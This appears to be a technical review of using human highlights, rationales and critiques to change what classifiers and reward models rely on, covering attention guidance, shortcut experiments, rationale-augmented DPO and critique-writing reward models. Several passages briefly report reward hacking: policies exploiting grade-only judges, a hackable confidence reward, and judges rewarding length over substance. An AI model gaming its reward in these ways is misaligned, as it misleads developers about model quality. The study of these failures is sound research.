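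A faithful explanation is not evidence that a model is good, because it may accurately show that the model relies on a shortcut. Developers want to change what the model relies on so that its faithful explanations are also plausible.

Training on human highlights directly rewards plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble human ones, and the usual explanation loss trains for that resemblance. A text generator trained on human explanations also tends to produce plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

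Faithfulness is harder to measure than plausibility because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, such as deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions, so conclusions can vary between tasks and models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility in a small sample of language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. But a correlation across existing models is weak evidence about what happens when models are trained with a loss that rewards plausibility.

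### Guided attention in a single layer

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a text model to tell positive from negative film reviews, with an added loss that pulled its top-layer attention weights towards highlighted words. They then examined the model with five attribution measures not used in training. One of these, attention rollout, combines the attention weights of all layers, and the other four also take the whole network into account.

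The upper rows of the table show how well each measure agrees with the human highlights. A score of 100 means every highlighted word ranks above every unhighlighted word, and random rankings score 50. The "strict" columns come from a second version of the training, which held the explanation loss close to the lowest value the model could reach when trained on that loss alone. The last three rows show F1, a measure of classification accuracy. All figures are averages of 15 runs.

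| | No guidance | Attention guided | Attention guided, strict | Rollout guided, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input × gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |
| DecompX with classifier head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
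| F1, familiar reviews | 94.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| F1, new film reviews | 91.0 | 93.1 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| F1, Yelp reviews | 94.4 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

Ordinary guidance more than doubled the agreement between top-layer attention and the highlights. ALTI rose by 5.5 points, and the other four measures barely changed.

A transformer can satisfy this loss in one layer because, by the top of the network, lower layers have already mixed information from the rest of the text into each word's vector. Suppose a lower layer of a reward model writes the answer's length into every word's vector, and the top layer then attends only to "dryer". The attention matches the annotator's highlight perfectly, but the vector at "dryer" contains the length, so the score can depend on length just as it did before. In Ferreira and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurements, agreement with the highlights rose in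 the top layer and stayed the same below it, which fits this account.

Accuracy on new domains still rose, by 2.1 points on the new film reviews and by less than a point on three other datasets. The models' better highlights don't seem to explain this gain. Much of it came from fewer bad runs, and across runs Ferreira and colleagues found no correlation between a model's agreement with the highlights and its accuracy on new domains. They don't identify what caused the gain.

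Strictly guiding attention still left most of the other measures unchanged. Strictly guiding rollout changed all of them, presumably because the loss applies to every layer and the network can't satisfy it by changing only the last one. It also lowered accuracy on both familiar and new data. Strictly guiding input × gradient did even worse, with an average F1 of 75.8 on the new film reviews and wide variation between runs.

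This drop in performance is weaker evidence against explanation supervision than it looks. The reviews had no planted shortcut, and the training highlights came from a heuristic applied to phrase-level sentiment ratings. Words outside the highlights may be real evidence about the review, so a model forced to ignore them should do worse. The experiment also measures reliance through attributions, which are imperfect, without changing any feature to see whether the output changes. It does show that agreement on the supervised measure is almost no evidence of changed reliance.

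*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* supervised last-layer attention on a wider range of problems, testing four text models on 14 versions of six tasks. Average performance improved in only 6 to 8 of the 14, depending on the model. The most encouraging result was that BERT's F1 for detecting arguments rose by 14% on unfamiliar topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. None of the other three models improved on unfamiliar topics, and two of them process text from left to right, as the language models behind most current reward models do.

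### Planted shortcuts in images

Researchers who plant a shortcut can measure a model's reliance on it without any attribution. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to recognise the garment. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. In training, the shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. In the main test, it matched only by chance, which is 10% of the time with ten kinds of garment.

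The human explanation was an outline of the garment. Dembinsky and colleagues added it to training through four objectives:

- Sufficiency blanks out everything except the garment and trains the network to give the same label.
- Uncertainty blanks out the garment and trains the network towards an even guess.
- Invariance penalises attribution outside the garment.
- Alignment trains the attribution map to match the garment's outline.

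Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the input, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the attribution.

Sufficiency raised accuracy in the main test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution constraints raised it by at most 1.6. The constraints had a much larger effect on the explanations, increasing the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 points on average. That gain was clearest in gradient-based maps, the type used in training, and weaker in methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

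Dembinsky and colleagues checked what the networks relied on by testing them on images that contained only the garment and images that contained only the shortcut. A network that scores 70% on garments alone and 40% on shortcuts alone has a 30-point difference in favour of the garment. Sufficiency shifted this difference towards the garment most reliably, especially for patches and backgrounds that strongly predicted the label. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on shortcuts alone, but often reduced accuracy on garments alone as well.

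None of the objectives stopped the model from relying on the tint. Blanking out the background removes a patch in the corner, but the tint also covers the garment, so that shortcut remains inside the garment's outline.

Faithfulness did not track accuracy or plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues tested it by removing the pixels that an attribution map ranked highest, then those it ranked lowest, and comparing how soon the prediction changed. With backgrounds that matched 95% of the time, the Sufficiency objective increased accuracy and reliance on the garment, but the faithfulness of all six kinds of attribution map fell. Using all four objectives together had a similar effect on networks trained with the strongest patch. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. Before the correction, maps that highlighted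 the patch had been faithful because the network did use it.

These figures probably overstate how well all four objectives work. The team chose each objective's weight by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, which a developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut wouldn't have. The ranking of the objectives still mostly holds, since each got the same advantage.

### Matching the features of the highlighted part

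The best positive result for highlights comes from Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, who use them to train internal features. Their image classifier has convolutional layers that extract features and a final layer that classifies them, with a new linear "mapping layer" in between. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the whole network on the labels, as usual.
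2. Blank out everything except the highlighted region, extract the features of this masked image, and update only the mapping layer so that the features of the full image come out looking like those of the masked one.

The final layer then receives nearly the same input as it would if the rest of the image were empty. Changing only the explanation map can't satisfy this objective, because the objective trains the features the classifier uses.

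In one experiment, the task was to tell simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. The highlight marked the tip of the triangle or an arc of the circle. For the shortcut, Tao and Shokri put a square in the top left corner of every fox picture and the top right corner of every cat picture. The table shows accuracy on pictures without squares:

| Training images | Labels, no squares in training | Highlights, no squares in training | Labels, squares in training | Gradient penalty, squares in training | Highlights, squares in training |
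|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.594 | 0.750 | 0.620 | 0.573 | 0.729 |
| 100 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.570 | 0.601 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 0.754 | 0.874 | 0.611 | 0.561 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 | 0.837 | 0.903 | 0.601 | 0.605 | 0.728 |

These results support both views. Without squares in training, the advantage of highlights shrank from 16 points at 50 images to 7 at 1,000, as the speed-up view predicts. With squares, training on labels alone did not improve accuracy between 50 and 1,000 images, and highlights stayed 9 to 16 points ahead. The original gradient penalty of 2017 did no better than labels alone. But highlights only partly removed the model's reliance on the shortcut. At 1,000 images, accuracy with highlights was 0.728 when training included squares and 0.903 when it didn't.

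The method also helped on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in the size of their beaks. With a coloured square as the shortcut and 60 training images, accuracy on clean photographs was 0.698 with labels, 0.733 with the gradient penalty and 0.878 with highlighted beaks. Tao and Shokri also removed the bodies from the fox and cat drawings, leaving triangles and circles. Among networks trained on 500 drawings without squares, those trained with highlights scored 0.890 on these shapes and those trained without highlights scored 0.764. This suggests that more of the networks trained with highlights had learned the rule about heads.

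One reason for caution is that the networks had two or three convolutional layers and were trained from scratch. Another is that Tao and Shokri tried several learning rates for their own method but report a single, higher one for training on labels. Poor tuning may therefore explain part of the gap, though it would not explain why labels made no progress once the squares were there. They also argue that highlights save money because their method needs a third to a tenth of the images. By their prices, a label costs 1.2 cents and a highlight another 3.6, so an explained image costs four times as much to annotate, and using a third as many images would not save money.

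### Penalising a concept inside the network

Attribution constraints can work when they act on a concept instead of on pixels or words. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv2, a pretrained image model, to tell land birds from water birds. In the training images, every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water, so the labels matched the background as well as the bird. In the test, each bird appeared on both backgrounds.

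To find the background inside the network, they took 64 birds, showed each on both backgrounds, and averaged the change in the network's internal activations. This gave a direction v along which activations move when only the background changes. The simplest version of their penalty is:

λ · E[(∇s(z) · v)²]

Here z is the activation, s(z) is the classifier's output, and the product measures how fast the output changes as z moves along v. The penalty is zero when small movements along v don't change the output. It is closely related to the 2017 gradient penalty, but uses the background direction instead of marked pixels.

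Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the attribution measure. Because the test changed the background directly, this is strong evidence that the model changed what it relied on.

When Fel and colleagues kept the direction v fixed during training, the network came to encode the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. The single-layer constraint on the film-review classifier failed in much the same way, with the computation shifting to a place the constraint didn't cover. Recomputing v regularly largely prevented this. In one comparison, recomputing it every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

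Applying the penalty requires knowing which concept is spurious and where the network represents it. An annotator's remark such as "I chose it for the bird, not the background" would name the concept but not locate it in the network. Finding the concept's direction required pairs of images with the same bird but different backgrounds.

### Training models to write reasons

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used human-written rationales to train six language models to give a label and then a rationale for it. Since the label came first, it could not depend on the generated rationale, so any benefit had to come from changes to the network that produced both.

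One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data contain many accidental cues. For example, sentences with "sleeping" or "nobody" are often contradictions. Ross, Peters and Marasović built a "hard" test set in which these cues suggest the wrong label. They also used two test sets that other researchers designed to expose shortcuts. The other task was to answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

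The results varied by task, model and amount of data. On sentence pairs, rationales helped the BART and GPT-2 models when training data were scarce. With more data, rationales made every model except the larger BART worse on at least some robustness tests. Two T5 models did worse with rationales on one shortcut test at every data size. On the common-sense questions, most gains on the hard set were no larger than the standard error. Within each family, the larger model generally benefited more, though the largest model tested had only 774 million parameters.

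The speed-up view fits a benefit that fades, but not one that turns into harm. Writing rationales may compete with the main task for a small network's capacity. This would also fit the advantage of larger models, but the experiments did not test it.

The content of the rationales mattered. With 1,000 sentence pairs, the larger BART gained 2.0 points on the hard set from real rationales and lost 2.5 from rationales shuffled between examples, so the gain did not come merely from the extra writing reducing overfitting. On the common-sense questions, explanations of why the right answer was right added 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong took away 3.7. When Ross, Peters and Marasović shortened those explanations, the harm shrank but remained. This is mildly worrying for preference data, where the reason given for choosing response A is often a criticism of response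 B.

Human rationales describe why a person would give the label, but a model can also learn to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions such as "if the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They obtained the correct replies by removing the hint and rerunning the original model. A second loss kept the model's ordinary answers close to what they had been, so the training was not meant to change what the model relied on.

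Those answers changed a little anyway, and the explanations changed with them. When the trained and original models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model described its own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments that depended on who was telling the story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. It did so even though every training explanation described the original model. Without the second loss, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's own.

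Tests inside the network suggest that this is because the explanation draws on the same computation as the answer, which the guided attention maps did not. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another and found that the positions that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss.

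The conditions for this effect are less clear. In one experiment, it appeared only when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour. But it also appeared when the explanations came from a different model that agreed with the original on 53% of examples, so 70% is not a general threshold. Each model learned to report on a single kind of cue, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

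A reward model trained this way might learn to state correctly that it would have preferred the other answer if the two had been equally long, yet still prefer the longer one. Its explanation would help a developer find the length bias but wouldn't correct it.

### From classifiers to reward models

Models' reliance on a shortcut changed most consistently when researchers gave them inputs in which the shortcut was missing or was the only thing that changed. Sufficiency and the method of Tao and Shokri blanked out the shortcut, while Fel and colleagues showed models the same birds on two backgrounds. Losses that compared an attribution map with a human highlight changed the map much more than the model's behaviour. Training models to write human rationales changed their behaviour, but not in a consistent direction. Training a model on its own counterfactual answers brought its explanations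 into line with its behaviour.

For a reward model, many shortcuts are spread through the whole answer, like the tint, rather than confined to one part, like the patch. A confident tone runs through the highlighted sentence as well as the rest of the answer, so cutting the answer down to its highlights would leave the tone in place. Cutting would only partly remove length as a shortcut. It would take out padding, but thorough answers would probably have more highlighted text, so the longer fragment would still tend to score higher.

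The classifier tests also detect reliance on an unwanted feature only when it changes a decision. As in the earlier two-feature example, a model could reach 97% worst-group accuracy and still rely on the feature enough for a policy to exploit it. However, a large pretrained model may already represent length and thoroughness separately, which a penalty on an internal concept requires.

The evidence closest to reward models comes from Fel and colleagues, who applied their penalty in DPO, where the margin between the preferred and rejected answers plays the role of the score gap. Penalising the margin's dependence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, made language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters less sycophantic. The preference data stayed the same and the models kept their general capabilities, but the researchers had to specify the unwanted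 concept before training.

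## Whether the reason must be written out when the reward model scores

A scalar reward model judges an answer in a single pass through its layers. If the answer is a twelve-step calculation with a slip in the ninth step, the model has to find the slip and decide how much it matters in that one pass. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this limits such models, and that a reward model should write out its assessment before it gives a number. On the strongest version of this view, reasons do little good as training material alone, but help when the model can read or write one as it scores.

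A critique that the model writes for itself gives it more steps of computation but no privileged information or new evidence about the answer, since the model produces the critique from the same prompt and answer. A critique from a stronger model also adds that model's knowledge.

In the wine-stain example, the reward model could learn during training to write notes like the annotator's about the dryer, then score answers without them. Alternatively, it could take a note about each answer as input every time it scores.

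### The rationale as a training target only

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the first design in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*. They used DPO to train the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy's implicit reward for an answer y to a prompt x is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the policy from before training gives to it, and β is a scale factor. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely.

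They start from the probability of the preference and the rationale e together, which the chain rule splits in two:

p(y_w beats y_l, e | x) = p(y_w beats y_l | x) · p(e | x, y_w beats y_l)

Taking the negative logarithm, and adding a weight γ, gives the loss for one pair:

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]) − γ log π(e | x, y_w beats y_l)

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with implicit rewards as the scores. The second is an auxiliary loss, which is low when the policy assigns a high probability to the rationale, given the prompt, both answers and the winner. Because the input includes the winner, the policy learns to write a justification for a verdict it is given. As with other auxiliary losses, nothing forces the implicit reward to depend on what the rationale mentions.

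The second term can also be much larger than the first. If a rationale has 60 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the second term is 41.6γ, whereas a pair with a score gap of 0.8 contributes 0.37 to the first. Unless γ is small, training mostly optimizes the writing of rationales.

In the main experiments, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote the rationales and was then trained on them, using up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of a model that had only learned to imitate good answers. On Orca, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. DPO with rationales reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and then passed 66%, which ordinary DPO never reached with the data available.

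On UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO got worse as the number of pairs grew. Just and colleagues suspect it was exploiting length, because the preferred answers average 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. This fits poorly with the speed-up view, at least up to 12,000 pairs, since a policy that gets worse with more comparisons isn't catching up.

Answer length is the best evidence that rationales change which features the model relies on. On UltraFeedback the average length fell from 2,066 with ordinary DPO to 1,299 with rationales, and on Orca it fell from 2,021 to 364. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. The shorter answers still won when GPT-4o judged them, even though it may share the common bias toward long answers.

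In Orca, however, the preferred answers are shorter than the rejected ones (784 characters against 978), so a preference for length in the labels can't explain why ordinary DPO wrote such long answers. No one padded an answer and measured how much its implicit reward changed. The policy also writes both the rationales and the answers, so practice at writing short rationales could shorten its answers regardless of what the rationales said.

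A control with shuffled rationales partly addresses that last worry. A policy trained on rationales from the wrong pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the right rationales, so the content matters. But such a large loss suggests that the mismatched text damaged the policy's writing in general, which makes the control a poor test of whether true reasons redirect a preference. A policy trained on rationales with their meaning reversed did less badly, winning 10% of comparisons and losing 87%.

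Vague rationales worked faster than detailed ones. Just and colleagues think this is because general reasons such as clarity and directness recur across pairs. That seems right, and it also means that thousands of rationales praising conciseness may act more like a general instruction to be brief than like corrections to individual comparisons.

### What the theory of rationales covers

Just and colleagues also analyse rationales with information theory. Let Z be the label, S the prompt with its two answers, and R the rationale. The conditional mutual information I(Z; R | S) is the number of bits the rationale adds about the label once S is known. Suppose S alone gives answer A a 65% chance of winning, as in the earlier example of divided annotators, which leaves 0.93 bits of uncertainty. A rationale that always supports the winner supplies all 0.93 bits. One that supports the winner 80%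 of the time supplies 0.25 bits, and one that does so half the time supplies none.

Their main theorem bounds the gap between a model's loss on n training examples and its true loss:

- With rationales: √(2v · (I(θ; Z) + δ + η) / n)
- Without rationales: √(2v · (I(θ; Z) + I(θ; S | Z)) / n)

Here θ is the model's learned weights, and v reflects how much the loss varies. I(θ; S | Z) measures how much the weights retain about the particular prompts and answers. With rationales, two small quantities, η and δ, replace this term. η limits what a rationale contains beyond the label, and δ limits what the weights retain about S beyond the label and the rationale.

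Both bounds shrink as 1/√n, so the theorem is about how fast a model learns. It also describes a different kind of model, since its predictor reads the rationale when it predicts the label, whereas the trained policy has no rationale to read. A useless rationale can also easily meet the theorem's conditions. "A is better" contains nothing beyond the label, so η is zero, and a predictor that reads it can ignore the answers, so δ can be zero as well. Hase and Bansal warned about this kind of leak. The theorem therefore gives the experiments little support.

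### A critique from another model

Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues used the second design in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024). They had a language model write a short critique of each answer, without telling it which answer was preferred. They then trained a scalar reward model to score each answer together with its critique. At test time, the same language model critiqued the new answers.

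The training set had 5,000 human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly in three categories of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The "hard chat" pairs include trick questions and rejected answers that are superficially appealing.

| Reward model built on | Critic | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | None | 64 | 60 | 55 |
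| Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 49 | 39 | 43 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 70 | 63 | 75 |
| Command R (35B) | None | 74 | 75 | 90 |
| Command R (35B) | Llama 2 Chat (7B) | 72 | 65 | 75 |
| Command R (35B) | GPT-4 Turbo | 82 | 74 | 87 |

The weak critic lowered accuracy in all three categories for both models. These drops show that the scores depended on the critiques, and that a critic's mistakes can cause the reward model to make mistakes too. Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques helped it only with hard chat.

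More data mostly removed the advantage of critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a larger model, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 90,000 without critiques, but the two kinds of reward model performed about equally by 200,000. The speed-up view predicts this pattern, but the advantage on hard chat persisted at every size, and 5,000 comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques still beat 200,000 without any.

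Neither exception shows that the critiques changed what training taught the model, because GPT-4 Turbo also critiqued the test answers. Ye and colleagues reply that the method does more than pass on the critic's knowledge, since their reward models beat Command R+ when it graded answers itself. But Command R+ was an easy baseline to beat. It got only 7% of the reasoning pairs right, or 37% when it wrote a critique first, while guessing would get about 50% right. This is probably because it often gave both answers the same grade out of 10, which counted as an error.

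### A critique from the reward model itself

Ankner and colleagues removed the outside critic from scoring. Their model keeps the language-model head that writes text and adds a second head that outputs the reward. Training has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model to write critiques, using examples from a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
2. Discard those examples and have the fine-tuned model write its own critique ĉ of every training answer.
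3. Train both heads on the new critiques, with the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w, ĉ_w) − r(x, y_l, ĉ_l)) + λ · L_critique, where L_critique is the ordinary language-model loss on the critiques.

To score a new answer, the model writes a critique and then computes the reward from the prompt, the answer and the critique. Its accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of classic scalar models by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers, win rate improved less, by 1.84 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.89 at 70 billion.

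The second step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it and trained the reward head on the large model's critiques, the win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points, to below those of the classic models. A reward head trained on the large model's critiques evidently does badly with the reward model's own.

Some of the headline gain may reflect the particular setup. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrained several designs from the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same set of comparisons. The standard reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench, the design of Ye and colleagues 87.3, and that of Ankner and colleagues 87.6. The two versions of their own method, Critic-RM, scored 89.6 and 90.5. Critic-RM uses no stronger teacher. The model writes several critiques of each answer, each with a grade, and training keeps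 only the pairs of answers whose average grades agree with the human label.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small test of whether reward models rely on answer format. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote most of the preferred solutions and GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones, and the two sets of solutions mark the final answer differently. A reward model can therefore gain accuracy by recognising the format. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the rejected solutions in the format of the preferred ones, the standard model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%. The two versions of Critic-RM fell less, from 83.7% to 83.0% and from 82.1% to 81.7%.

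This is better evidence of changed reliance than any of the accuracy gains, because only the format changed, but it covers only one cue in one benchmark. Because of the filtering, Critic-RM also trained on a cleaner set of comparisons than the standard model did, which might have reduced its reliance on format even without the critiques.

### Human reasons in MM-RLHF

The critiques so far all came from language models, but *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started from human-written ones. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking answers to questions about images and videos, and wrote down their reasons. A 7-billion-parameter model then learned to write critiques and to score answers with a critique as input.

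The team tested several versions on 170 pairs. The last column gives the share of questions where the model ranked every pair of answers correctly.

| Critiques in training | Critique at scoring | Pairs correct | Questions fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75% | 50% |
| Annotators' own words | Model's | 79% | 57% |
| Annotators' reasons, expanded by GPT-4o | Model's | 85% | 67% |
| Annotators' reasons, expanded by GPT-4o | Human | 93% | 87% |

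The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, and they improved accuracy by only 4 points, little more than the sampling error on a test this small. The expanded versions did better. Most of the gain came from long answers, where accuracy rose from 70% to 100%, while on short answers it fell from 79% to 71%. Long answers contain more to check, so this fits the idea that a critique helps by letting the model work through the answer before scoring it.

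The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because a human critique of a test answer nearly reveals the annotator's verdict and leaves the model little to judge. The result still suggests that the main bottleneck is the quality of the critique used at scoring, rather than the scoring head.

Zhang and colleagues trained the scoring head on the reference critiques rather than the model's own. Ankner and colleagues found that doing this hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues' model still beat its baseline, but they didn't try training the head on the model's own critiques, which might have worked better still.

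### The missing control

The table in *MM-RLHF* doesn't include a model that trains with critiques but scores without them, which is the most important comparison here. If that model did as well as the one that writes critiques, the benefit would come from how training changed the shared layers. If it did no better than the model without critiques, the benefit would depend on having the written reason available during scoring.

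None of these studies of reward models ran that control. Ankner and colleagues compared a model that had critiques in both training and scoring with one that had them in neither. Ye and colleagues deliberately kept the training and test conditions the same. Just and colleagues trained a policy with rationales and used it without them, but they had no version that could read a rationale when scoring, and no separate reward model.

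Deleting the critique from a finished model would not be a fair test. Its reward head would never have scored an answer on its own, and Ankner and colleagues found that merely changing the critiques' author was enough to do damage. A fairer version would read the score off at the end of the answer, before any critique, and keep the critique as a training target:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ · L_critique

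This loss is the same as Ankner and colleagues' except that the reward no longer takes ĉ as an input. One could then compare all three models on ordinary pairs and on pairs with a planted cue such as padding.

The closest results come from outside language reward models and are mixed. Ross, Peters and Marasović found that writing rationales after the label had inconsistent effects on their classifiers. In the coloured-cube experiments, the auxiliary reason loss helped much more with camera images than with lists of object properties. So a reason can change a model's behaviour even if it is absent when the model scores, but less reliably than the gains from critiques written at scoring might suggest.

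### What has replaced these designs

Most models from 2024 and early 2025 attached a scoring head to a language model and taught it to write critiques by imitation. Newer systems tend to drop the head and express the verdict in words. GenRM, one of the early examples in Wu's survey, predicts the reward as a token, and DeepSeek-GRM also writes the principles behind its scores. *EnGRICH*, from October 2026, trains a model to write a critique followed by a choice of A or B, and grades the critiques against human ones.

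Reinforcement learning has replaced much of the training by imitation. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a generative reward model without human feedback, partly by rewarding critiques that are similar in meaning to the model's other critiques. Rewarding outlier critiques instead made performance worse, as did rewarding the model's confidence in individual tokens. The confidence reward led to uniform, overconfident critiques, so a reward for critiques can itself be hacked.

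*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent comparison of models that write out their reasoning with models that do not. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, graded answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce those grades from about 164,000 examples. Some learned from the grades alone, while the others also learned to reproduce the large model's reasoning and wrote out their own before grading. The figures show agreement with the large model on 738 new examples, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

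| Judge's size | Before training, no reasoning | Before training, with reasoning | Trained on grades alone | Trained on reasoning and grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 8.1 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| 4B | 44.0 | 53.1 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| 8B | 46.3 | 53.7 | 87.8 | 88.7 |

Before training, writing out the reasoning added 7 to 9 points for the two larger models. (The smallest model often skipped the reasoning even when it was switched on.) After training, the difference was 2 points or less in either direction. So with enough labels, a model that gives only a grade can match one that reasons first, as long as the answers resemble those in training. But when the judges were used as rewards, policies exploited the grade-only ones far more easily.

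This comparison also combines the two factors, since the reasoning judges had reasons both in training and at scoring. But Qwen3 models can run with their reasoning switched off, so the missing control should now be easy to run. One could mix some grade-only examples into a reasoning judge's training, switch the reasoning off, and test it against a judge trained without reasons. The result would also matter in practice. Liu and colleagues note that a reasoning judge can use at least as much computing power as the policy it grades, and they set aside as many machines for the judge as for training the policy. If the benefit survived with the reasoning switched off, developers would need to generate reasons only during training, not for every answer they score.

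## Whether supervised critiques stop reward models being right for the wrong reasons

Many current generative reward models learn by reinforcement learning. For each comparison, the model writes several assessments, each with a critique and then a verdict of A or B. It earns 1 for a verdict that matches the annotator's choice and 0 for one that doesn't. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then gives assessment i an advantage:

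A_i = (R_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes assessments with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an assessment shares the same advantage, so the critique gets full credit for a correct verdict even if the critique had no influence on that verdict.

### Half of all guesses are right

Being right for the wrong reasons is a much bigger problem in comparisons than in mathematics, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. A wrong derivation rarely ends in the right number, but a bad critique can easily end in the right verdict because there are only two to choose from. Suppose a model identifies the real difference between the answers in 40% of its critiques and always gets those verdicts right. In the other 60%, it relies on something irrelevant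 and its verdict is a guess. Half of the guesses are right, so 70% of all verdicts are right. If every critique with a right verdict is rewarded, 43% of the rewarded critiques are worthless. With 1,000 equally plausible answers instead of two, the share would be 0.15%. People who build mathematics training sets often drop multiple-choice questions for this reason or rewrite them without the options, but a comparison can't be rewritten that way.

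Pure guessing only adds noise. In the example, sound critiques earn an average reward of 1 and guesses earn 0.5, so training still favours sound critiques, but more slowly. Critiques that beat guessing without being sound are a worse problem. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons, while a small model that checks both answers carefully reaches the right verdict only 65% of the time. Critiques that praise the longer answer then earn more than careful ones, and training on more comparisons from the same source reinforces this pattern.

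Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often right verdicts come with bad critiques on HelpSteer3, a public dataset whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. A language model extracted the core arguments from the human and machine critiques and computed an F1 score, which is high only if the machine critique covers most of the human arguments and adds few others. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it scored 0.5 or less. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a specialised generative reward model. On mathematics problems, right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

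### Rationale consistency

A more detailed measure comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In February 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, defined "rationale consistency" as the share of the annotators' reasons that a model recovers. (To keep the two papers apart, Zongqi Wang is the lead author of the January paper on human feedback, and Binghai Wang of this one.)

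They used GPT-5 to split the written reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate, checkable points, dropping vague remarks and duplicates. They kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance before its verdict. A second language model then scores how well each of the model's reasons j matches each human reason i, giving s_ij between 0 and 1. The last step pairs the two lists so that the total is as high as possible, using each reason at most once:

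RC = average over comparisons of (max Σ s_ij) / (number of human reasons)

The one-to-one rule stops a single broad reason from matching several human ones.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips. They had to be about playing in advance to relieve stress and stay within a limit of 100. The annotators noted that answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, as the annotators had. But o3 found three of these four points, for a score of 0.75, while o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading that promised to stay under 100 characters, without checking B's length.

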